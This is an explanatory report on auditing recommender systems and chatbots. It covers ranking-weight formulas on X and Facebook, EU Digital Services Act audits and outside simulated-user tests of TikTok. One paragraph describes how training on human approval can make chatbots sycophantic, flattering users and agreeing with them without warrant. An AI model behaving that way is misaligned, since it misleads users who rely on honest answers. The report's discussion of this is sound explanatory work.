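# Independent audits of AI systems that influence people

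## How opaque systems influence people, and what an audit is

In an AI audit, an auditor gathers evidence about an AI system, or the company that runs it, and reports how well it meets stated criteria. The term "audit" is also used in accounting, but Danaé Metaxa, a computer scientist interviewed in Penn Engineering's *Opening AI’s Black Box* (2026), traces the methods of AI audits to the 1960s, when social scientists began testing whether employers and lenders obeyed new civil rights laws. This report covers audits of two kinds of software that shape what people read and believe. Recommender systems choose and order what each user sees on services such as YouTube, TikTok, Facebook and X (formerly Twitter). Chatbots such as ChatGPT answer questions and give advice. Users of both see the output but not the reasons for it, and the engineers who built the system can only partly explain those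 reasons.

### From predictions to a feed

When someone opens the main feed on X, software first gathers candidate posts, about 1,700 of them in the 2025 code that Bekavac and Mayer (2026) traced step by step in *A Code-Level Audit of X*. A ranking model trained on records of past behaviour then estimates how likely the user is to like each post, reply to it, repost it and so on. In *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan summarises this estimate as a question of how similar users engaged with similar posts.

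The system multiplies each estimated probability p by a weight w, a number that the company chooses, and adds up the products. Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, write the score of a post as a plain sum:

S = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

Posts with high scores go to the top, subject to filters, adjustments for variety and ad slots. In 2023 X gave a reply a weight of 13.5, a repost 1 and a like 0.5. In the weights it published in August 2026, the reply was down to 5.

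These weights apply to predictions, but many users think they apply to counts. After X published a penalty of 234 for a report and a weight of 0.5 for a like, a rumour spread that one report cancels 468 likes. JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's AI-assisted reading of the code, explains that the 234 multiplies the predicted chance that a particular viewer will report the post, which is usually tiny. It adds that the formula subtracts nothing when somebody does report the post.

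An invented example shows how much turns on the weights. Suppose that a like has weight 1, a reply 10 and a long view 2, and that the model makes these predictions for one user:

| | Weight | Post A: photographs of a restored bridge | Post B: a jibe at people who cycle to work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a like | 1 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Chance of a reply | 10 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| Chance of a long view | 2 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
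| Score | | 0.20 + 0.10 + 0.60 = **0.90** | 0.05 + 1.00 + 0.50 = **1.55** |

The jibe ranks first, although the user is four times as likely to like the bridge and more likely to spend time on it. Nearly two thirds of the jibe's score comes from replies, and those replies are angry. Somebody decided that a reply was worth ten likes, perhaps because replies looked like conversation, and the model had learned that jibes draw replies, so the jibe came first without anyone writing a rule in favour of anger. With a reply weight below about 2.8, the bridge would have come first.

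Something similar happened at Facebook after it adopted a formula in 2018 that was meant to favour friends and family. The formula gave a reshare thirty times the weight of a like. Emoji reactions, including "angry", counted for five likes, according to Nieman Lab's (2021) summary of a Washington Post investigation. By 2019 Facebook's own staff had found that viral posts were much more likely to contain misinformation. The company cut the reshare weight to 1.5 in 2020 but kept a high weight for comments. In his essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan suspects that this only shifted the reward to posts that start arguments, but he cannot be sure because the leaked documents he used mostly end there.

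A high reply weight may not always favour bad content. Li and Gao class replies as thoughtful engagement because writing one takes effort. Among tweets with the same total engagement in their 2024 election data, replies made up 33.0% of the engagement with tweets linking to low-credibility sources and 46.4% with tweets linking to high-credibility ones. When they rebuilt X's 2023 algorithm in a simulation, changing the weights did little to narrow the gap in exposure between these two groups of tweets, and sometimes widened it. The formula has no term for the tone of a reply, so a considered answer and an insult count equally. An auditor who knew every weight would still have to find out which kind of reply tweets in the feed were getting.

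Training can give chatbots a problem similar to the one in ranked feeds. People compare pairs of answers or press a thumbs-up button, and the developer uses these judgements to train a second model that predicts how much people will approve of an answer. The developer then adjusts the chatbot so that its answers score better on that prediction. If people tend to rate an answer more highly when it agrees with them or praises their work, the adjustment pushes the chatbot towards agreement and praise, even when they are unwarranted. Researchers call the result sycophancy, and it can arise without any engineer intending it. Its strength depends on who rates the answers and what else the developer rewards. For example, raters who check facts and mark down empty praise would make the chatbot less sycophantic.

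### Two meanings of "black box"

People may call such systems black boxes because the owner hides how they work, or because they work through numbers that nobody, including the owner, can interpret as reasons. Disclosure can end the secrecy, but it is not enough to make the numbers understandable.

One cause of opacity is secrecy. An outsider who had all the code behind the invented example, but not the weight given to a reply, could not tell which post would rank higher. Bekavac and Mayer met this obstacle in X's 2025 release of its recommender, which ran to about 615,000 lines of code but set all 30 ranking weights to 0.0 because the real values were in a configuration outside the release. They found 13 such "dead-ends", places where running code depends on a model, list, service or setting that X had not published. A company can fix a missing number by publishing it, and X has since published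 some. Its August 2026 release included the weights for different signals, according to a TechCrunch report that Slashdot carried.

Such disclosure goes out of date. Mick's *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* reports that the weight on a predicted "not interested" went through five values between August and December 2026, from −43.2 to −55.72. Mick is a single user who reads the releases with an AI's help, so the exact figures may not be reliable. A harder problem, which Bekavac and Mayer take from earlier work, is that outsiders cannot confirm that a company runs the code it publishes.

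People can read the weights in a ranking formula, but not how the models arrive at the probabilities. The 2006 Netflix Prize, a public contest to predict film ratings, is a simple example. The most successful programs inferred hidden attributes of films from viewing records alone. An attribute might correspond roughly to "comedy", but the program stored it as an anonymous number and predicted just as well without a name for it. Today's ranking models are far larger. When Twitter first released code in 2023, it withheld the trained models because publishing them would have violated users' privacy. Narayanan concluded in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* that nobody could use the code to explain why a given user saw a given tweet.

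Publishing the models would have let outsiders run them, which is useful, but someone can run a model without being able to understand how it works. This is clearer in the newer parts of X's system, where Grok, a large language model, can label posts as "spam" or "low quality" and filters then act on the label. Bekavac and Mayer point out that even an auditor who had Grok's instructions and weights might get a different label when running it again on the same post, so they want companies to store the outputs as well.

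Auditors often have to judge a system they cannot explain. In *Can AI be Auditable?*, Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025) distinguish auditability from explainability. They say an auditor can check a system against a standard if its makers have kept adequate records and given adequate access, even if no one can follow its reasoning. How far this works in practice is an open question, and depends partly on what the auditor is trying to establish.

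### What "controlling behaviour" can mean

The claim that algorithms control people can mean anything from a measurable shift in average behavior to the steering of a particular person. Suppose that a new ranking rule raises the share of users who pass on a false story from 4% to 5%. On a platform with 100 million users, that is a million more people, which could matter a great deal in an election. Yet 95% of users still do not pass the story on, and no one could identify the individuals who do so because of the rule. Steering a particular person means adapting the system's output to that person's responses until they do something they would not otherwise have done. A shift in an average does not establish that this happened, or that the system manipulated anyone, meaning that it influenced them by deceiving them or exploiting their weaknesses.

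Recommendation systems are good at finding what will do well across a large crowd but poor at guessing what one person will do next. Narayanan notes in his Knight First Amendment Institute essay that users on most platforms engage with fewer than 1% of the posts recommended to them, and on TikTok with a little over 5%.

Evidence about what people see is even weaker than evidence about what they do. Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) describes a study of 715 X users that compared each person's stated values with two feeds, one from accounts the person followed and one chosen by the algorithm. The algorithm was more likely to amplify posts that conflicted with a user's values. This finding is troubling for a company that says it shows people what they want, but it does not show whether seeing those posts changed anyone's behavior.

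Randomised experiments can reveal how a feed influences people, but they can miss effects that spread between users. The experimenter changes the feed for some users and compares them with the rest, assuming that the change does not affect those other users. If a feed damages public debate, it damages it for both groups, so the comparison may show no difference.

### The parts of an audit

Verma and colleagues define an audit as a systematic, independent and evidence-based evaluation, usually against standards set beforehand. Its main parts are criteria, evidence, independence and a conclusion. Metaxa's group at Penn had all four when it tested how accurately chatbots answer questions about abortion law. The criterion was the law in each US state, which allowed the group to judge whether an answer was correct. The evidence was thousands of answers, and the university lab neither built nor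 ran the chatbots. The group concluded that the chatbots answered about 78% of questions correctly on average, but as few as 44% for North Dakota, which restricts abortion heavily, compared with 99% for Vermont.

People disagree most about independence. Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024), in *AI auditing*, call an auditor internal if the auditor has any contract with the audited company. This includes the "independent auditors" whom EU law requires large platforms to hire. Verma and colleagues use "internal" only for a company's own audit team and treat outside audit firms as external. Three terms avoid this confusion. In an internal audit, employees examine a system that other employees built. In a commissioned audit, the company hires an outsider, either voluntarily or because the law requires it. In a wholly outside audit, the auditor has no contract with the company and often does not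 have its consent.

Outside auditors are free to publish but usually lack information. Insiders and hired firms can get that information, but they depend on the company for their pay. Auditors who are independent of the company may still have an interest in the result, though their findings can be right anyway. According to Metaxa, competitors carried out one of the earliest audits of this sort. Rival airlines noticed that SABRE, the booking system that American Airlines had developed, kept leaving out their flights, and they compiled records of its search results. The US Civil Aeronautics Board opened an investigation in 1983 and eventually banned such "display bias".

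### Evidence and access

An auditor can draw on four kinds of evidence. Logs are automatic, time-stamped records of what a system received, did and produced. Documents include design papers, risk assessments and the company's own test results. Access to the model lets the auditor examine it or run it. In behaviour tests, the auditor chooses inputs and analyses the responses.

The evidence an auditor can collect depends on their access, and researchers distinguish three kinds. Black-box access lets an auditor only send inputs and see outputs, which is enough for behaviour tests. White-box access lets an auditor inspect a model's weights and internal activations (the numbers it computes as it runs), and run or retrain the model. Outside-the-box access covers what surrounds the model: training data, documents, internal test results, logs and staff.

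The question of whether paying for a blue checkmark on X increases reach shows why one kind of evidence cannot replace another. Bekavac and Mayer found that the 2023 code multiplied the scores of paying authors by 4 for their followers and by 2 for everyone else. In the 2025 code those boosts no longer run, but the checkmark is still an input to the ranking model, and the release does not show its effect. A behaviour test could compare the reach of similar accounts with and without the checkmark, though it would struggle to separate the effect of the ranking from readers' response to the badge. Somebody with access to the model could score the same post twice, changing only the checkmark. Documents might record why engineers removed the boosts, and logs would show which settings were live on a given day. Bekavac and Mayer had none of this evidence, but they could say where to look and what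 to ask for.

### Audit-washing

A weak audit can be worse than none. The German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* uses "audit-washing" for an inadequate audit that gives false assurance, so that a company takes credit for scrutiny it has not really faced. One of its examples comes from US privacy settlements that require companies to obtain outside assessments. Google submitted an assessment that suggested perfect compliance, although in the same period courts had ruled against the company in several cases, some of which suggested violations of federal wiretapping law. The criteria were weak because such assessors check a company against its own goals, which it can meet perfectly if they are modest.

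Facebook's civil rights audit, which the company commissioned in 2018, had a different weakness. The auditors had no fixed standard against which Facebook could pass or fail, and no way to make it act. In their severe final report in 2020, they called some of the company's decisions "significant setbacks for civil rights". Sheryl Sandberg, then Facebook's chief operating officer, promised to adopt more of their proposals, though not "every change they call for".

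## The European Union's yearly audits of large platforms

The strictest rules of the European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) apply to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. Facebook, Instagram, YouTube, TikTok and X are all above that threshold. Article 37 requires each of these services to have an independent audit at least once a year. Unlike Facebook's civil rights auditors, DSA auditors check the company against a fixed standard, the articles of the law. They can't make the company act either, but the European Commission, the EU's executive body, can fine it up to 6% of its yearly worldwide turnover.

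### What the law requires

The company chooses the auditor, signs the contract and pays the fee, so these are commissioned audits, although the law calls them independent. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) sets out the detailed rules. The company has to check beforehand that the firm has enough expertise, including in recommender systems, and no conflict of interest. A firm that helped build the relevant systems, or advised the company on complying with the DSA, should not audit them, but the firm that audits the company's accounts may. Firms can also work together or subcontract to fill gaps in their skills.

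On paper, auditors get broad access. Before the audit starts, the company must give the auditor a description of its internal controls, the benchmarks it uses to judge its own compliance, and an explanation of its algorithmic systems. It must then provide all the data the audit needs, including personal data, and access to its computer systems, testing environments, staff and premises. This amounts to full outside-the-box access and could include much white-box access too. The company is not allowed to influence the auditor's methods or choice of samples.

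The rules on testing are weaker. An auditor must always test the company's internal controls, which are the procedures it uses to comply with the law. For each obligation, the auditor must also analyse the available information, such as documents and logs. But experiments to see whether the service meets an obligation, including tests of its algorithms, are compulsory only if the auditor has "reasonable doubts" or considers them necessary. The regulation's preamble recommends testing algorithmic systems in general, for example in simulated environments or by collecting data from the live service, but the binding article does not require this. An auditor who looks less closely is also less likely to develop the doubts that would make testing compulsory.

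For each obligation, the auditor gives one of three conclusions: "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". Each conclusion requires "reasonable assurance", which the regulation defines as a high but not absolute level. A single negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative. If the auditor cannot reach a conclusion with that much confidence, the report has to explain why. Accountants call this a disclaimer of opinion. The company then has three months to publish the report, with sensitive passages blacked out, and also reports how it will respond to the auditor's recommendations.

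Four articles matter most for feeds. Article 27 requires a platform to explain the main parameters of its recommender systems in plain language and, where it offers several versions, to let users choose between them. Article 38 requires the largest services to offer at least one version that does not rely on profiling, the use of personal data to predict what someone is like or will want. Article 34 requires the company to assess the "systemic risks" of its service every year, such as risks to elections, public health and children, and Article 35 requires it to reduce them. An auditor can check whether a platform meets its duties to explain and to offer a choice without finding out whether the feed harms anyone, but this is much harder for the duties to assess and reduce risks.

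### Methods made for ledgers

In the first round of audits, the auditors of Facebook, Instagram, YouTube and TikTok worked to ISAE 3000, an international standard for assurance work other than audits of past financial statements. Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Checkbox*, list five techniques that it takes over from financial auditing:

- **Inspection** means examining records, policies, settings or samples of code.
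- **Observation** means watching someone carry out a procedure, such as a moderator dealing with a complaint.
- **Inquiry** means questioning people who know the system, usually managers.
- **Confirmation** means getting evidence directly from a third party, as when an accountant asks a bank for a client's balance.
- **Re-performance** means carrying out a procedure again independently, for example recalculating the interest on a loan.

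All five check how something works at a particular moment. That suits financial audits, because an approval procedure that works in March will normally work in June unless somebody changes it. Companies change feeds all the time. Even if the engineers leave the code alone, the models take in new data on users' behaviour, and each user gets a different result. An accountant who recalculates the interest on a loan should get the same answer as before, but an auditor who reloads a feed may see different posts even when nothing is wrong, and it takes many repetitions to tell normal variation from a fault.

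Confirmation is also difficult because only YouTube has a full record of what it recommended, whereas an auditor can check a client's balance against the bank's own record. Users could supply part of YouTube's record, but somebody would have to recruit them and collect the data.

Inspection depends on documents and explanations that may be wrong. Solarova and colleagues cite a study of the explanations TikTok gave users for why it was showing them a video. For accounts that had never posted a comment, the explanation on 34% of videos was "You commented on similar videos". An auditor inspecting this feature could have found that it existed and used plain language, but would have had to compare the explanation with what the accounts had done to find that it was false.

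The old techniques work well for many duties in the DSA, such as naming a contact point or answering complaints on time. For duties that concern algorithms, Solarova and colleagues propose adding simulated users, which are automated accounts with scripted habits.

### The first round

Nineteen services published audit reports at the end of 2024. Three large accounting firms, EY, Deloitte and KPMG, carried out 17 of the audits, according to Albert's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, an analysis for the DSA Observatory at the University of Amsterdam. EY audited Facebook, Instagram, YouTube, Pinterest and Snapchat. KPMG audited TikTok, Deloitte audited LinkedIn, and the consultancy FTI Consulting audited X.

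EY mostly copied its criteria for auditing Facebook from the law. Holznagel, in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, another DSA Observatory analysis, found that EY pasted in the text of each article and added Facebook's definition where the company had defined a vague term. For instance, the DSA requires platforms to suspend people who "frequently" post manifestly illegal content. Facebook defined "frequently" as seven infringements in a year, after which it would block the person for 24 hours. Holznagel considers this surprisingly lenient. He found no place where EY interpreted the law for itself or called one of Facebook's definitions inadequate, and the contract between the two companies stated that EY would give no opinions on legal interpretation.

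He objects that an auditor who works this way assesses whether the company complies with its own reading of the law, while Article 37 requires an assessment of compliance with the law itself. The objection is sound, but the European Commission is partly to blame, because its regulation requires auditors to base their criteria on information from the company, including its benchmarks. Under the preamble, if a company meets its own benchmark but the auditor has reservations about that benchmark, the conclusion should be "positive with comments". A company that sets itself an easy benchmark may therefore receive only a comment.

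For recommender systems, both the definitions and the methods varied. *From Ambiguity to Accountability* (Chapman, 2025) compared how platforms defined the "main parameters" that Article 27 obliges them to explain. TikTok defined them as "broad categories of signals", Snap defined them as the primary factors determining the output, and YouTube and X did not define them. The law also requires the tool for choosing between feeds to be "directly and easily accessible". TikTok defined that phrase but blacked out the definition in the published report, so readers cannot tell what standard its auditor applied.

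To check whether a user's choice changed the feed, EY seems to have relied on documents for Facebook, looking at a published description of the system and some sample changes. For YouTube, it compared recommendations before and after changing the settings, which Chapman considers the most robust method of the round. FTI had planned substantive testing at X but could not do it for lack of resources.

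The YouTube check could show that a setting had some effect, but not what the recommendations did to the people who received them. In Google's *Independent Audit on YouTube* (2024), which covers August 2023 to May 2024, EY declined to give "any form of assurance on the design, operation, and monitoring" of the algorithmic systems. It explained that algorithms may not always work as intended and may contain their programmers' biases. KPMG's report on TikTok and Deloitte's on LinkedIn contain similar statements.

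Holznagel calls this a white flag, since a suspicion that an algorithm may be faulty is a reason to examine it. In EY's defense, accountants routinely list what their opinions do not cover, and EY had examined parts of YouTube's algorithms where it thought a particular obligation called for it. But Articles 34 and 35 cover risks from the recommender system itself, and it is hard to see how an auditor could judge whether YouTube had assessed those risks properly without some view of how the system behaves. EY looked at the scores and thresholds YouTube had given each risk and at YouTube's reasons for them, but Holznagel could not tell whether EY had ever questioned them.

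Albert found that in all 19 reports, auditors checked whether the company had a documented process for assessing risks and had matched each risk with a countermeasure. Companies must also assess risks before launching any feature likely to have a "critical impact" on those risks. The auditors of AliExpress, Booking.com and Google Search recommended clearer internal policies on when to do these assessments. They avoided saying that a particular feature should have been assessed, because that would have required their own view of what counts as critical.

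### Facebook's option without profiling

A Facebook setting shows what this kind of audit can miss. Article 38 entitles users to a feed without profiling, and Facebook offered one. Campaigners pointed out that the option was "non-sticky", meaning users had to keep choosing it to stay out of the profiled feed. EY's report did not mention this as a problem.

A check of documents could easily have led to a positive conclusion. Using the text of Article 38 as the criterion, the auditor would have asked whether Facebook provides at least one option without profiling. The auditor would have found such an option in Facebook's description of its system and confirmed through screenshots or the interface that users could reach it.

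An auditor with a phone could have selected the unprofiled feed, closed the app, opened it again later and noted which feed appeared. The auditor could then have measured the size of the problem from logs. Suppose, using invented figures, that 1,000 people choose the unprofiled feed and each opens the app ten times in the following week. If the setting lasts, all 10,000 visits are free of profiling. If it resets every time and people choose it again on only one visit in ten, 9,000 visits lead to the profiled feed. An auditor could not tell from the documents which case was true.

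The phone test would not have been enough, because a setting that keeps resetting still passes if the criterion is only that an option exists. To fail it, the auditor would have to interpret the law as requiring a choice that lasts, and EY had agreed not to give legal interpretations. Holznagel suspects this is why EY overlooked the problem.

FTI found out more at X by checking whether each recommender system had an option without profiling. One of them, Conversations, did not. X added the option shortly before the audit ended, too late for FTI to test it properly.

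### The second round

KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) is the best overview of the second round of reports, which the companies published in late 2025. KPMG has a commercial interest because it sells these audits and carried out some of the ones it counted. Anyone can check its counts against the published reports, but its view that outcomes are steadily improving deserves more caution.

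| | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Services in the comparison | 19 | 23 |
| Conclusions on single obligations: positive | 72% | 79% |
| Positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Negative | 11% | 6% |
| Services with a negative overall opinion | 84% | 83% |

Negative conclusions on individual obligations almost halved, but the share of services with a negative overall opinion hardly changed, because a single negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative. If each obligation had a 6% chance of a negative conclusion, independently of the others, a service with 50 obligations would have a chance of about 4.5% (0.94⁵⁰) of avoiding one. A negative overall opinion is therefore a poor measure of how badly a company has done. In the second round, 19 services received a negative overall opinion. Stripchat was the only service with a wholly positive opinion, and Snapchat got "positive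 with comments". Facebook and Instagram received no overall opinion.

The better figures for individual obligations may partly reflect better compliance, since companies had a year to fix their procedures. They may also have other causes. The three percentages exclude obligations on which auditors gave no conclusion, so the average improves when an auditor gives no conclusion instead of a negative one. Four services were new to the comparison, and X had replaced a strict auditor with one that gave it no negative conclusions. KPMG does not separate these effects.

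The share of negative audit conclusions fell from between 13% and 25% to zero for the duties to explain recommender systems and to offer one without profiling. But KPMG also reports that many platforms still give too little detail about how they weight their parameters. If a platform names replies as a main parameter but doesn't say how much they count, users cannot predict the order of posts.

These duties also don't cover a feed's effects on people. A platform can explain its feed clearly and offer an alternative while the feed still draws people into a rabbit hole. Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the EU told TikTok to change its For You feed.

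Auditors were much more likely to fail companies on duties they could check against a definite list or deadline. Article 16(5) requires platforms to tell people promptly what they have decided about reported content and how to challenge the decision. KPMG found that 43% of conclusions on this duty were negative, compared with 9% on the duty to reduce systemic risks. But only 30% of conclusions on the systemic risk duty were fully positive. Another 43% were positive with comments, and in 17% of cases the auditor could not reach a conclusion.

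In at least one exception, an auditor gave a platform a negative conclusion under Article 25, which forbids interfaces that deceive or manipulate users, because of its infinite scroll and time-limited offers. KPMG does not name the platform. The case suggests that a hired auditor can judge manipulation when it is willing to.

### X and its two auditors

The Commission opened proceedings against X in December 2023, partly over its management of systemic risks. FTI still audited those duties from March to August 2024 and published its findings in X's *Independent Audit*, which is often critical and easy to follow. It accepted that X had carried out a risk assessment after the deadline, but found the process "not rigorous enough". X had not fully assessed each of its recommender systems. It also treated its "Freedom of Speech, Not Reach" policy, under which it leaves some borderline posts up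 but shows them to fewer people, purely as a way of reducing risk. FTI wanted X to consider whether the policy also created risks, since the posts stay on the platform.

FTI found X's countermeasures ineffective as well. X did not measure how well they worked and had not applied them to its algorithmic systems. Albert reports that FTI gave negative conclusions on Article 34(2), which lists the factors a risk assessment must consider, and on Article 35(1). No other auditor gave a negative conclusion on risk management in the first round.

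Auditors have a legal right to all necessary data, but FTI did not get everything it asked for. In some areas it collected less evidence because X regarded information as commercially or legally privileged. X also once said that it had separately assessed the risks from its use of data, but it failed to produce the assessment.

X refused to carry out FTI's recommendations on risk management. It argued that the Commission was still investigating, that the duties were unclear and that the Commission might disagree with FTI. For the second round, X hired a different auditor, BDO. Of the 19 services from the first round, only X and AliExpress changed auditors. Changing auditors is legal, and some EU audit rules require it periodically to stop auditors from growing too close to their clients. But Albert suspects that X wanted a firm it could expect to stay silent, because BDO belongs to an industry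 group that advises auditors to withhold conclusions during investigations. The timing is consistent with his suspicion but does not prove it.

Accounts of BDO's audit differ. KPMG writes that X received only "positive" or "positive with comments" on single obligations and a negative opinion overall. Albert writes that BDO gave no conclusion where the Commission was investigating. BDO's report on X shows that each account is partly right. The report deals with 75 provisions:

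- On 51 provisions BDO concluded "positive" or "positive with comments".
- On 14 provisions it examined only the design of X's procedures, because X had reported no occasion to use them between August 2024 and June 2025.
- On 10 provisions, all under investigation, it gave no conclusion. They cover the handling of reported content, manipulative design, the assessment and reduction of risks, the public archive of advertisements and researchers' access to data.

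The 14 provisions include the duty to suspend people who frequently post manifestly illegal content. It is surprising that a platform of X's size had no occasion to do this in ten months. A year earlier, FTI had found that X complied with the duty, though it wanted X to publish more detail about suspensions and develop a procedure for monitoring people who repeatedly share illegal content.

BDO called its overall opinion "Negative (Qualified)" and said that without the investigations it would have been "positive with comments". A reader who sees that X got a negative opinion two years running could easily think BDO had confirmed FTI's criticism, but BDO gave no view on it. Under the European Commission's regulation, an overall opinion is negative if at least one conclusion is negative, and BDO had no negative conclusions, so the label also fits the regulation poorly. Facebook and Instagram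 were in a similar position and received no overall opinion, which describes the situation better.

FTI's stricter audit had gaps too. On 5 December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million for breaking transparency rules. According to KPMG, one reason was that X's archive of advertisements lacked essential data and was hard to access. In 2024 FTI had found that X complied with the duty to keep this archive and that the archive contained the required information, though FTI suggested better search tools. The archive may have changed between the two examinations. Still, FTI had passed the archive and the other auditor had given no conclusion, so the Commission got no warning of this breach from the audits. The fine did not concern X's management of systemic risks, which the Commission was still investigating.

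### Silence during investigations

EY had likewise withheld conclusions on 14 provisions for Facebook, and KPMG had done so on six for TikTok. The auditors argued, roughly, that they need sufficient evidence to give an opinion with reasonable assurance. They said they could not know whether they had it during a Commission investigation, because the Commission may hold important evidence that they have not seen and that might show the company is breaking the law. BDO added that it had not received enough documentation of the reasons for the proceedings against X to identify all the risks or design suitable checks.

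The European Contact Group, an industry body whose members include EY, Deloitte, KPMG and BDO, recommended this approach in a position paper. Albert thinks the firms also fear being sued or disciplined if they approve something that the Commission later condemns. That fear is reasonable for firms whose business depends on a reputation for being right, but the public gains little from an auditor who avoids difficult questions.

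Holznagel replies that nothing in Article 37 allows an auditor to skip a provision because a regulator is investigating it. He also considers other excuses the audit firms might have offered. Confidential material does not justify silence, because a company can black it out before publication. EY could not blame a lack of cooperation, since it wrote that Facebook had cooperated fully. The right against self-incrimination gives companies only limited protection, and none of the auditors had invoked it.

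The auditors' best support is the clause in the European Commission's regulation on cases where they cannot reach reasonable assurance. But that clause covers auditors who are unable to reach a conclusion, and an investigation takes away none of the data, systems or staff that the company must make available. Someone else may always hold evidence the auditor has not seen, which is one reason the law requires a high level of confidence rather than certainty. Under the regulation, outside signs of a problem can also give rise to the "reasonable doubts" that make tests compulsory. Holznagel counts the opening of an investigation as such a sign, and if he is right, an investigation should lead to more testing.

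FTI had already found a way to report its findings while leaving the Commission free to disagree. Its report on X states that the audit does not prejudge any proceedings by the EU institutions. Albert notes that the Commission has not formally said whether auditors may stay silent. Until it does, audit firms have little reason to take the risk that FTI took.

Investigations can last for years. The European Commission opened proceedings against Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, in April 2024. It published its provisional view on 3 December 2026, in *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), that Meta had not properly assessed or reduced the risk of scam advertisements. It said that millions of these advertisements had been shown billions of times in the EU, and that the risk had stayed largely unchanged through Meta's first four yearly risk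 assessments. Meta can still contest these findings. In the first round of audits, EY gave no conclusion on Facebook's risk assessment. In the second, many of the provisions for Facebook and Instagram again had no conclusion because of the investigations.

In the first round, auditors issued disclaimers on risk management for AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. By early December 2026 the Commission had fined AliExpress €550 million in a case about illegal, unsafe and counterfeit goods, and the EU had told TikTok to change its feed. With the provisional findings against Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, the EU had acted against all four services. The Commission investigates where it already suspects a problem, so the overlap is not a coincidence, but it means the auditors gave no opinion on risk management at the services where their evidence would have been most useful.

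Disclaimers can also make a company look better than it is. When Meta published the first reports, it announced that over 90% of the conclusions showed full compliance and that none was "adverse" (Meta, 2024). Both statements can be true of an audit that leaves out 14 provisions, because a disclaimer is not an adverse conclusion. Readers of the announcement would probably not have known that the audit left out the assessment of systemic risks.

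### The third round

*5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) surveys the third-round reports that companies had published by 1 December, when some were still unpublished. The clearest disagreement between an auditor and a client concerned Pornhub, which again refused to verify the age of all its users. The company argued that doing so would drive people to less safe sites and endanger adults' privacy. FTI, the auditor it had hired, rejected this argument and found for the second year running that Pornhub was not complying with its duty to protect minors.

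Auditors now have more official guidance to judge by. The Commission published guidelines on protecting minors in July 2025, and Scott and Jahangir found that most companies compare their procedures with them. Auditors can therefore use the guidelines as a criterion instead of the company's own definition. The audits also cover more than before. Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act audits* explains that the third round includes the Code of Conduct on Disinformation, a set of voluntary commitments.

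The audits will soon cover chatbots, since the Commission added ChatGPT to its list of very large search engines in August 2026 (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). Under the European Commission's regulation, a first audit covers a period that starts four months after the company receives notice, and the auditor must finish within a year of that start. ChatGPT's first audited period should therefore begin around the end of 2026, with a report due about a year later. The regulation's preamble mentions chat functions built on large language models. It says auditors should look at the company's controls first and choose tests based on how strong those controls are. An auditor who is easily satisfied with OpenAI's procedures might therefore do little testing of ChatGPT itself.

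## Testing TikTok from outside with simulated users

Outsiders can test a feed by running simulated users and recording what each one receives. TikTok suits this method because its main feed, For You, responds strongly to what a user watches, and a script can let some videos play and swipe past others. The auditor has only black-box access but does not depend on TikTok for pay or evidence.

### The steps of an audit

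The risks named in the DSA, such as harm to mental well-being, are too broad to test directly. In *Auditing Recommender Systems*, Meßmer and Degeling (2023) advise auditors to start with a concrete scenario that names the person affected, the harm and the part of the platform involved. One of their examples is a young adult in a personal crisis whose feed shows too much self-harm content.

Solarova and colleagues worked out such a test for Article 28(2), which forbids platforms to show minors advertising based on profiling. Their proposal has six steps:

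1. Create two sets of accounts with the same mix of interests, genders and EU countries. One set has ages from 14 to 17, the other from 18 to 25.
2. Give each account an interest, such as beauty or gaming, by searching for videos on that topic and watching them.
3. Have every account use the feed for up to an hour a day for 20 days, reacting to videos by fixed rules.
4. Record everything that TikTok shows each account.
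5. Label the advertisements and their topics.
6. Compare how often the advertisements match the interests of the minors and of the adults, who serve as the control group.

If the two sets differ only in age, a gap too large to be chance must come from age. But the proposal's rule for interpreting the result is faulty. Under that rule, the auditor concludes that TikTok profiles minors unless they see significantly fewer matching advertisements than adults do. If both groups saw only a handful of advertisements, no difference would be significant, and the auditor would conclude that TikTok profiles minors simply because there was too little data. The rule can also miss real profiling, since minors may get fewer matching advertisements than adults and still get far more than chance would produce.

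### Sources of error

Two TikTok accounts that behave identically still get different feeds. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues, 2025) repeated older audits and ran identical accounts side by side to measure this noise. The hashtags in the two feeds overlapped by only 10% on average. For example, if dieting videos make up 12% of one account's feed and 18% of an identical account's, then finding 20% in the feed of an account set to a younger age is almost no evidence that age matters. Auditors can account for this noise by running several identical control accounts at the same time, repeating the test with new accounts, and counting only differences much larger than those between the controls.

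Session length can reverse a result. When Mosnar and colleagues had accounts like videos on chosen topics, the share of those videos in the feed fell for about the first 1,000 videos and then rose sharply. An auditor who stopped at 500 would have reported that liking a topic makes it appear less often. Plotting the results over time guards against this. A related problem arises when accounts run for unequal lengths. Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues (2025) solved it in *TikTok's recommendations skewed towards Republican content during the 2024 U.S. presidential race* by pairing accounts. If one of a pair watched 300 videos and the other 500, they used only the first 300 from each.

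TikTok also tries to detect and ban automated accounts, since propagandists use them too. It banned five of Mosnar and colleagues' accounts before their audit ended and 15 more afterwards. In Italy, it banned accounts so fast that the team could not run the audit there. Ibrahim and colleagues made each account pause for an hour after every ten videos. Even so, bans, internet failures and runs that were too short left them with 323 usable runs out of 567.

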